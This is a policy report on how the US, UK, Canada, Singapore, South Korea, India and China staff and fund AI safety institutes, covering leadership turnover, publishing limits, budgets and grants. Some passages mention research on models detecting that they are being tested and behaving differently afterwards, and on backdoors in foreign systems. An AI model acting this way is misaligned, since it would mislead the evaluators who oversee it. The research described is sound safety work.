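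## What happened when the United States tried to recruit safety researchers?

The British institute may struggle to keep its researchers once their contracts run out. The American centre has had a more basic problem, because since 2025 its government has repeatedly changed who leads it and what it can publish. Both bodies began by hiring a similar mix of officials, professors and people from the AI safety field.

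### The recruits of 2024

Elizabeth Kelly became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. She was a lawyer who came from the White House, where she had advised President Joe Biden on economic policy and worked on his 2023 executive order on AI. During her year in charge, the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release and began working with similar bodies abroad, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

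In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced more of the institute's leaders. The best known was Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety. At OpenAI he had run the team that worked on aligning language models and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR.

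VentureBeat had reported in March that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the plan to appoint Christiano. Its two anonymous sources said staff feared for the institute's objectivity because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much AI safety research, and to longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. One source also complained that officials had rushed him through the hiring process. Raimondo appointed him the next month, saying the institute needed the country's top talent and that the people she had chosen were the best in their fields.

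Her statement defended Christiano's ability but didn't address the complaint about how the department had hired him. Two sources can't show how common the objections were at an agency with more than 3,000 employees. But the complaint about haste resembles the worry about Britain's exemptions from open competition, and any government that hires quickly from such a small field will probably face similar complaints.

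Two of the other leaders came from universities. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, became a senior adviser. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, had run the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and before that managed research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies. Reich has returned to Stanford, and Russell appears to have returned to the institute.

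Christiano stayed on after both Raimondo and Kelly had left, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described him as head of AI safety in July 2026. Kelly left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies that had agreed to let her institute test their models. None of the five senior British recruits is known to have made a similar move.

### Why new staff were easy to dismiss

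Career civil servants in the United States are normally hard to dismiss, but agencies can dismiss them much more easily during an initial probationary period, typically a year. On the day President Trump took office in January 2025, the federal personnel office suggested in a memo that agencies consider firing probationary employees.

Virtually all of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). The institute had done most of its hiring within the past year, so dismissing probationary employees could have removed almost everybody, whereas an older agency would have lost only its latest recruits. Even experienced officials could be on probation, because officials who transfer between agencies also go on probation, as do some who are promoted into management.

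Reports emerged in February of a plan to dismiss probationary employees at NIST. Lawfare puts the number at 497, which was about 15% of the agency's staff. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) quotes several critics, including Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He argued that the savings would be trivial and that the country would lose its ability to notice when AI was likely to create nuclear or biological risks. The institute was also short of people to defend it, because Kelly had just left and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year.

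The personnel office later revised its memo to say that it wasn't directing agencies to dismiss staff on probation. The Foundation for American Innovation had reported by early March that the threat to the institute had not materialized. The episode may still have made recruitment harder, though there are no figures to test this. Job security is one of the few things a government can usually offer that a company can't, and applicants had just seen that their first year at the institute might not be secure.

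### The first renaming

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". He complained in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never been able to limit anyone, because its agreements and guidelines were voluntary.

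The centre's duties changed more than Lutnick's remarks suggested. It would compare American AI systems with those of rival countries, and check foreign systems for malign influence and backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. It would also argue internationally against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, so a researcher like Christiano could continue much of the same work, though someone with Reich's interests would have found less to do.

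Trump's AI Action Plan gave the centre more work in July 2025. NIST counts seventeen tasks for it in the plan, from measurement research to national security evaluations.

### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the centre, but he was out of the job within days. Unlike Kelly, Burns was a working safety researcher. At OpenAI he had led a well-known study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and according to his online profile, he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024.

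According to the Commerce Department, Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when it selected Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk's summary, The Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign and was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

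The accounts also differ on whether Burns ever held the job. Transformer says the White House removed him four days into his tenure. Mitchell's article originally said he would leave the centre, and now says only that the department had picked him. This difference may be minor, because a new director could easily spend the first four days on paperwork.

The Post's account is more convincing on why Burns left. Commerce's statement doesn't explain the change of mind, whereas the administration had an obvious quarrel with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared it a supply chain risk, and the two sides were in court. Commerce presumably knew where Burns had been working, so most likely the department approved him and the White House overruled it.

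This is a serious problem for recruitment because most people who have tested or trained frontier models learned to do it at a handful of companies. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung from two of them. If a quarrel with one company can disqualify its former staff, the American centre has fewer people to choose from. Researchers at other companies might also hesitate to resign for a government job they could lose if their former employer fell out with the White House.

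### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Fall was a safer choice politically. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a technical research non-profit. He had managed a lot of government science, but he wasn't known for work on frontier models.

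Fall resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reports that a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department hadn't said so in April, when its spokesman announced that Fall would be the centre's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. In a letter published on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had abruptly ousted both Burns and Fall. The evidence for this is much weaker in Fall's case, since Axios describes a resignation and mentions no pressure from the White House.

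Fall had little influence on the biggest decision about frontier models during his time at the centre, when the administration imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. The centre's researchers had the access that outside academics want, but it made little difference to the decision. By Transformer's account, the centre seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do, but the outcome depended on a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

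Arvind Raman then became acting director of the centre. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026), before he was sworn in as director of NIST on 30 June. He therefore moved from a university into government, but he runs the whole standards agency and leads the centre as an extra duty. Commerce said in July that it expected to name a new director within weeks. On 8 November, nearly 16 weeks later, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

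### Did the centre stop publishing?

The centre had begun to disclose less before Fall left. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

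A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre could still test models and share its findings within government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, but told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

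Some Republicans disliked the idea too. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

Then on 23 July the centre and the British institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Its publication rules out a complete and lasting ban on evaluation reports. The pause may have applied mainly to American models, which the new executive order's early-access arrangements covered. The assessment fits that reading, because it discusses the leading American models only as a group and doesn't name them. Officials may instead have relaxed the pause by July, or made an exception for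 a project with Britain.

The centre has since published other work. NIST's list of the centre's output includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and a set of practices for handling incidents while training and testing models. The centre is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for uplift studies. The incident practices and the draft both use the term "super intelligence", so they must date from after the second renaming in the autumn. ABC News therefore overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

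The centre may also be limited in which topics it can cover. Under the AI Action Plan, it was meant to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. In his August letter, Khanna cited reports that the centre had dropped this material from its latest evaluations, and asked the Commerce Department whether future tests would include it. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyberattacks, but it was a preliminary report published a week after the model's release, so it is weak evidence that the centre left the material out deliberately.

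An academic who joined the centre could reasonably expect to publish on how to test a model, but seems much less likely to be able to publish what a test found about an American model. For many safety researchers, those findings would be the main reason to take the job.

### Closer to the White House

NIST adopted the administration's new vocabulary almost at once. Its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump's order on the term. By mid-October the centre was called CAISSI. Its duties hardly changed, but its position in the government was becoming less clear.

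On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government made decisions on AI. According to a Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, so the White House may already have had a say in running the centre when the department withdrew its choice of Burns for the job that month.

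In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story published by ABC News, that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The planned transfer may not have happened by then, or the two reports may describe the same change in different words. An informal arrangement would make it hard for Congress or the public to find out who can overrule the centre's scientists.

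Critics fear that politics will affect findings on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down results to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. In August, before the reported move, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026). Her concern has become more pressing since October, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

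Others think that officials close to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money. The export controls on Mythos and Fable give this view some support, because the centre had technical knowledge but little say in the decision. Britain also moved its institute closer to the head of government in 2026, by transferring it to the Cabinet Office. The institute has continued to publish, so closeness to power evidently doesn't have to mean secrecy. But the American centre is in a weaker position, because its reports were said to be on hold already and it had no permanent director to argue for releasing them.

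ABC News gives no example of an official changing a finding, but that is only slightly reassuring because outsiders can't check reports they haven't seen. The White House's interest had not led to more funding by November.

### Money and staff

Published figures for the centre's budget differ, mostly because some include a temporary loan. The table lists them alongside the British budget and the main proposals for an increase.

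| Amount a year | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The centre's regular allocation from Congress |
| About $15 million | The same, plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| $20 million | Proposed in the AI Security and Innovation Act |
| At least $84 million | The Institute for Progress's estimate of what the centre needs |
| About $89 million | UK AISI's budget of £66 million |
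| $100 million | Proposed in a draft of the Great American AI Act |

ABC News puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts its funding at just over a sixth. The loan explains the difference. The $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can afford in the long run. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more, based its estimate of the centre's needs on the work that the AI Action Plan requires to make the country ready for AI. By that estimate, the centre has less than a fifth of the money it needs, even with the loan.

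Recent staff numbers are harder to find. Transformer says the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If that refers to the 100 or so technical staff that UK AISI reports, the American centre has at most about 30. It could have more if the comparison covers all the British institute's staff. Either way, it has probably grown since 2024, when it had about a dozen.

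The difference in size may be affecting results. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about tests on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. The centre might have reported problems privately. But a recruit who wants to see their work improve a model has more public evidence that this happens at the British institute.

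The centre describes itself to applicants as "a startup within government" with small teams. It accepts only US citizens for technical jobs, while the British institute also accepts foreigners. This rule excludes the many foreign researchers at American universities and companies, including some who have spent their whole careers in the United States.

Both parties in Congress have shown interest in giving the centre more money. In June 2026 the House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would make the centre permanent in law. According to FedScoop, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed raising its funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported him. Transformer instead reports that House rules capped the amount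 at $20 million and stopped larger proposals before they were formally introduced. Both accounts could be true, since Obernolte may have raised the idea knowing he couldn't put it to a vote.

Permanent status might help recruitment more than the extra $10 million would. Transformer suggests greater stability could attract talent, and an administration would find it harder to close the centre or change its purpose if Congress wrote its duties into law. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and some committee members have discussed placing it in the Energy, War or State Department. None of these changes alone would stop a White House from rejecting a director because of the person's former employer.

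## How do governments use researchers who stay in universities?

Several governments have left researchers where they were and paid for their work through universities or public research bodies. This avoided some of the problems seen in the United States, whose centre has struggled to keep a director, and in Britain, which hires many of its testers on two-year contracts. Britain also funds outside researchers through UK AISI.

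### Canada

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, putting a small office in a ministry and leaving most of the research to others. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, the ministry's office coordinates policy and deals with other countries, while the research runs in two streams. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, manages the stream in which researchers propose their own projects. The other stream covers topics chosen by the government and is carried out by the National Research Council, a federal body with its own scientists. It had begun 13 projects, on topics such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents.

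Two professors, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal, direct CIFAR's programme, which has C$27 million of federal money. A council advises CIFAR on running the programme. Its members come from Canada's three national AI institutes, the National Research Council and elsewhere, according to Brooks (2025) in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*.

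Researchers choose what to propose, but the directors decide which subjects are eligible. In February 2025 Papernot and Régis said they would begin with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term possibility that a superhuman AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). They also excluded AI's energy use and other environmental effects, so that the money would go to safety research. The exclusion of longer-term risks seems to have softened, because a year later *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) listed the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems among the programme's concerns, alongside bias, disinformation and cyberattacks.

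CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, an average of C$200,000 each. In one project, the Vector Institute in Toronto tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. In another, Mila in Montreal is studying the risks of companion chatbots and designing safeguards for vulnerable users. The awards came to less than a tenth of the C$27 million, so either the programme started slowly or CIFAR is keeping most of the money for later years.

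The professors who win these grants remain university employees, and a grant doesn't entitle them to see unreleased models. Hemmadi reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* that the government hadn't decided whether to assess models before their release when the institute opened. It has since signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer, on safety research and testing. In April 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. OpenAI had banned the person responsible for a mass shooting in British Columbia from using ChatGPT but hadn't alerted the police, so "protocols" most likely means the company's procedures for dealing with dangerous users rather than its unreleased models. Both arrangements are with the institute, so a professor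 funded by CIFAR would still need separate permission.

Canada started by funding professors and now seems to want to do more of its own testing, which professors are badly placed to do. In June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced a national AI strategy that would expand the institute's ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". McLauchlan (2026) reports in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that the strategy pledged C$50 million to the institute and paid for about 70 more CIFAR chairs, which support AI researchers at universities. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

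### Singapore, South Korea, India and China

Singapore chose an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. Since October 2022, a year before Britain founded its institute, the centre has had a S$50 million grant (about US$37 million) from the National Research Foundation and IMDA, the government agency for digital industries and media. The centre works on "trust technologies", a wider field than AI safety that also includes privacy and secure data sharing.

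In Singapore the government agency and the university direct the work together. IMDA handles digital policy, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute describes the centre as the national leader in research on trust technologies. The institute chose four initial areas: testing, safe model design, checking the origin and accuracy of content, and governance. The researchers are based at the university, among academics and doctoral students, and their results inform government policy as scientific advice. As in Canada, the institute would need an agreement with a developer to see an unreleased model, and a small country has less to offer in return than Britain or the United States. Singapore has put more effort into joint exercises, including one it led with Britain to test models in several languages. Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

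South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a large government-funded laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, moved there from Seoul Women's University, where he was a professor of information security. ETRI's researchers are neither ministry civil servants nor university staff. Their public employer has its own engineers and laboratories, but they don't have a university's students. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also gives the institute a legal basis, which the British and American bodies lack.

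India has a more dispersed arrangement, which it calls "hub and spoke". The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and the spokes are universities, companies and ministries. According to a note from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, academic institutions join the hub and take up projects. IndiaAI wants the work to suit the developing world, and the choice of topics reflects this. One batch of projects reported by ETV Bharat included tools to detect faked voices and forged signatures, and an evaluation of gender bias in language models for farming. The Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur leads another project, on detecting deepfakes. Researchers in London or San Francisco might not call all of this AI safety, though a biased model could give farmers bad advice.

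China's version is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together universities and research institutes including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It appeared in public at the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and gave foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to, which they hadn't had a few months earlier. In its first months it mostly represented Chinese experts abroad, while its members continued their own research under their own names. An association like this can represent many experts while employing few of them, but responsibility for testing a particular model is less clear.

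### What British grants buy

UK AISI has run three main grant schemes. The oldest, the Systemic Safety Grants, paid for research on how AI could disrupt hospitals, courts, financial markets and other institutions.

| Scheme | Size of each award | Applications and awards | How projects were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 | More than 300 applications, 20 awards | Outside reviewers and a panel, then UK AISI |
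| Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | – | Expression of interest, then a full application prepared with a UK AISI researcher |
| Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | More than 800 applications, 60 awards at first | Shortlist, then expert reviewers and a moderation board |

For the Systemic Safety Grants, more than 150 outside reviewers cut the list of proposals to 82, which a panel then judged on merit and likely impact. The UK AI Security Institute made the final choice, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. Universities led 17 of the 20 winning projects, many of them in departments that had little to do with frontier models. Carl Macrae at Nottingham set out to design a way to investigate and learn from AI accidents. At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang studied how a machine should decide between two options when neither is better but they aren't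 equal.

UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, keeps researchers closer to the institute. Shortlisted applicants work on their full proposals with a "research sponsor" from the institute, and winners attend regular progress meetings. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the research must be work that wouldn't happen without the money. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after receiving reports on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A large university can easily wait for its money, but a small non-profit may find that difficult.

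The Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million, is much bigger. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. But the British research agency ARIA had already put £59 million into one programme, Safeguarded AI. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had raised £27 million, enough for an average award of about £450,000.

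Part of that money came from AI companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers, as are the Canadian and Australian institutes, research funders such as ARIA, and private foundations. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven advisory board members, most of them professors. One is Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a non-profit that is among the winners. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, though large grant programmes have ways of keeping advisers out of decisions about their own organisations.

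UK AISI asked applicants to look for ways either to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, or to design systems that don't try. The institute assessed each proposal for relevance, feasibility, originality, the strength of the team and whether anyone could act on the results. It then worked with 101 shortlisted teams on their plans and budgets before the final review, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

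One grant went to Maksym Andriushchenko, Sahar Abdelnabi and Jonas Geiping in Tübingen, who are using it to employ five full-time researchers for two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026). They study whether a model can detect that it is being tested. If it can, it might behave well in the test and differently afterwards, which would make a good result unreliable. The team plans to build datasets to measure this ability, probes to look for signs of it in a model's internal activity, and ways to suppress it. It will also train "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. Much of this work doesn't require a company's unreleased model, and the team has promised to publish its tools for anyone to use.

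Bei Jiang, a fellow at Amii, the AI institute in Edmonton, Alberta, leads a second, much smaller project. She has C$165,000 for a year, with an option to extend for another, plus computing and advice (Amii, 2026). The money pays for perhaps one or two junior researchers and some of a professor's time. Jiang studies failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it, but a service that handles 100 million will produce about a hundred cases. Other fields have statistical methods for estimating the chance of events they have rarely or never observed, and Jiang wants to adapt these to language models.

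Jiang's grant also shows how two governments can share a programme. Canada committed C$1 million to the Alignment Project, through which CIFAR's safety programme funds her and three other Canadian researchers. The British institute chose their research questions, and the Canadian government pays for the work. This seems to benefit both countries, since Britain gets more research and Canada doesn't have to set up its own alignment programme.

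Other winners include two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome, to the control of AI systems. Two other winners, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, are testing a training method borrowed from physics. Ordinary training adjusts a model step by step until it performs well, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions it will settle on. Their method should reach solutions with known probabilities, which might let developers steer training away from the bad ones. They still have to find out whether it works on large models.

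The first results are arriving. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), a paper on a way of teaching models good behaviour part-way through training, credits the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Computing time can matter as much as money. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), from the non-profit Geodesic Research, says the work was possible only because UK AISI gave the researchers time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. It is too early to judge the portfolio because most projects have been running for less than a year.

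In February the government promised a second round of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project for the summer of 2026. By August the institute was saying on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but it had just lost several members of its alignment team to Geoffrey Irving's new non-profit. The programme had relied on that team to help applicants shape their projects and to supply researchers for them to talk to, so the departures may explain the decision.

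### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

British security agencies work with academics through the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced in November 2024 with an initial £8.2 million. The partnership includes GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and the universities of Oxford and Belfast. It studies the security of AI systems and their effect on national security, for example how an attacker might corrupt a model's training data, or how a hostile state might use AI in cyberattacks.

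LASR funds doctoral students at Oxford. They join a university department, have academic supervisors and earn an ordinary doctorate. The agencies get research on problems they care about and a chance to meet people they may later want to hire. This could be a good way around UK AISI's problem vetting recruits from abroad, because a foreign student who spends four years in Oxford would usually have lived in Britain long enough for a Counter Terrorism Check. But a thesis has to be public, or nearly so, and the agencies' most interesting problems are often secret, so students probably work on the general version of a problem and leave its application to people with clearance.

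### The Alan Turing Institute

LASR's academics joined a programme that the government had designed for security work. Ministers later tried to turn the Alan Turing Institute towards security too, with much less agreement. Five universities and a research council had founded it in 2015 as the national institute for data science, and it added AI to its remit two years later. Many of its researchers were fellows who kept their university posts. They worked on health, the environment, public policy and online safety as well as defence.

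In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr. He wanted defence and national security at the core of the institute's work, and suggested that it needed leaders with a background in those fields. He also wrote that the government, which was paying the institute £100 million over five years, could review the longer-term arrangement the following year. The institute could hardly survive without this money, so staff had good reason to read the letter as an ultimatum.

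The government argued that Britain needed its own AI expertise for defence and intelligence, and that the Turing already had a respected defence programme with links to the intelligence agencies. It also pointed to criticism that the institute had taken on too many projects and was weakly governed. The institute's managers partly accepted the criticism, and had begun to close projects and concentrate on health, the environment and defence before Kyle wrote.

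More than 90 staff had already signed a letter in December 2024 expressing no confidence in the leadership. The closures ended work on online safety, housing and health inequality, and about 50 people learned that their jobs were at risk. In August 2025 a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, and warned that the threat to the funding could make the institute collapse. Others objected that a national institute with a public purpose should serve more than one part of government. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she was leaving.

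The case for reforming the institute was stronger than the case for focusing it on security. An institute with too many projects needs to choose among them, but it could have chosen health, and changing the subject doesn't fix poor management. The government's best argument is that universities can study health and the environment without a national institute, while few of them can handle classified work. The objectors' best reply is that UK AISI, LASR and the defence ministry's own laboratory were already working on AI and security, but nobody had arranged to continue the projects that closed.

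### Is it better to hire researchers or to fund them?

Institute employees and university researchers differ most clearly in their access to models. UK AISI's employees have tested many unreleased models, whereas its grants offer cloud computing and credits for using models that companies already sell. Companies give in-house testers access voluntarily, as the dispute reported by Kelly showed, but testers who sometimes lose access are still better placed than professors who never had it. Access to unreleased models hardly matters for some research. The ELLIS team can train a small model to recognise tests, and Jiang can develop her statistics on any model that answers enough questions.

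Governments also get results faster from researchers they hire, at least once those researchers are in post. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. The Challenge Fund, which is quick by academic standards, takes about eight to ten weeks to decide on an application, and the project begins after that. The Alignment Project closed its first round on 10 September 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, and announced the awards more than five months later. Canada took seven months from founding its institute to naming its first ten projects. The gap is smaller for a government starting from nothing, because it must first spend months recruiting and vetting staff.

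Governments can reach a wider range of researchers through grants than through hiring. The Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. No government office could employ so many economists, physicists, statisticians and cognitive scientists, and most of them wouldn't have wanted to move anyway. The applications don't yet show that these researchers' ideas are useful, and the narrower group inside an institute may know better which problems matter. The winners came from only eight countries.

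The argument for training students at universities is strong, but there is little evidence to support it. Professors with grants can take on doctoral students, some of whom will later supervise students of their own. The Digital Trust Centre in Singapore funds doctoral scholarships, and one of the students on its website hopes to become an academic in the same field. Government institutes mostly hire people trained elsewhere. But no government has published figures on how many of the students it funds stay in AI safety, and companies may hire them as soon as they graduate. A researcher can also combine government work with a doctorate, as Xander Davies does at UK AISI.

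Tenured professors are certainly safer from politics than government researchers, but not everyone who works in a university is. When an American administration changes its mind about AI safety, a professor at Berkeley still has a job, while Collin Burns lost his within days. The Canadian programme has also survived the change of prime minister from Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney, though this was a mild test because both are Liberals. The Turing Institute is the main evidence that university links offer limited protection. Ministers still used its core grant to change its purpose, though the people who lost their jobs were mostly its own employees, since the fellows had universities to go back to. Cancelling the Alignment Project's second round had a similar but milder effect, because a postdoc whose contract ends with a grant is no more secure than an official on a 24-month appointment.

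Funding from several sources should protect researchers better than funding from one ministry. The Alignment Project has more than a dozen backers, so its existing grants might survive if one withdrew, but nobody has tested this. Comparing Britain with Canada and Singapore would show little for now, because the countries differ in size, wealth and influence over AI companies as well as in where their researchers work.

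## Has the movement changed what the field studies?

A government can decide researchers' topics more directly by hiring them than by giving them grants. The usual claim is that government jobs have drawn effort towards evaluations, safety cases and security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and away from bias, long-range theory and other subjects. The two halves of this claim need separate evidence, because in a growing field, security work could expand quickly without anyone giving up work on bias.

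If the movement of researchers changed what the field studies, topics should have begun to shift after the first researchers moved into government in 2023, and those who moved should have changed subject more than similar researchers who stayed. The neglected subjects should also have lost researchers or papers, not just a share of a larger total. Nobody has published a study that tests all three predictions. The evidence so far consists of the British institute's account of its own plans, the published work of a few researchers, and several counts of papers, most of which leave out government.

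### The renaming of February 2025

The critics' best evidence came when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He insisted that its work "won't change", but his department said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Both statements can be true only if the institute was already doing little work on those subjects.

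Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which checks that AI products are safe and fit for use. The institute would concentrate on the most serious risks. It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and Kyle told it to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Loss of human control therefore remained one of the institute's concerns.

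Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, defended the new name by saying that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). That fairly describes most of its early testing, but not what ministers had promised. In 2023 Rishi Sunak had said the institute would explore everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. That year, Hogarth's own taskforce had also brought in Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang to develop tests of models' social effects.

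Critics complained that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". One of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, said he was "deeply concerned". In October 2025, Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called Adam Beaumont's appointment a further step away from safety, the AI Security Institute's original priority.

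The disagreement about bias is partly about how the institute should use its access to models. Those who want it to study bias can point out that a grant scheme doesn't give its winners early access to frontier models. Those who disagree can reply that nobody needs an unreleased model to find out whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men, but testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon may require a version without safeguards and staff with security clearance. It is reasonable for the institute to do such security tests and leave bias to outside researchers, provided they have the money to study it.

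### The agenda before and after

The institute released a full research agenda on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the renaming, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The table compares the agenda with the institute's earlier remit and tests.

| Subject | Before the renaming | Agenda of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Part of the early tests | One of six risk areas, with more than 80 automated tests |
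| Chemistry and biology | Part of the early tests | One of six, with the details kept secret |
| Crime | Within the remit | One of six, with a new team |
| AI acting without human control | Within the remit | One of six |
| Effects on society | Within the remit | Two of six, on resilience and on human influence |
| Models' safeguards | Part of the early tests | A separate programme |
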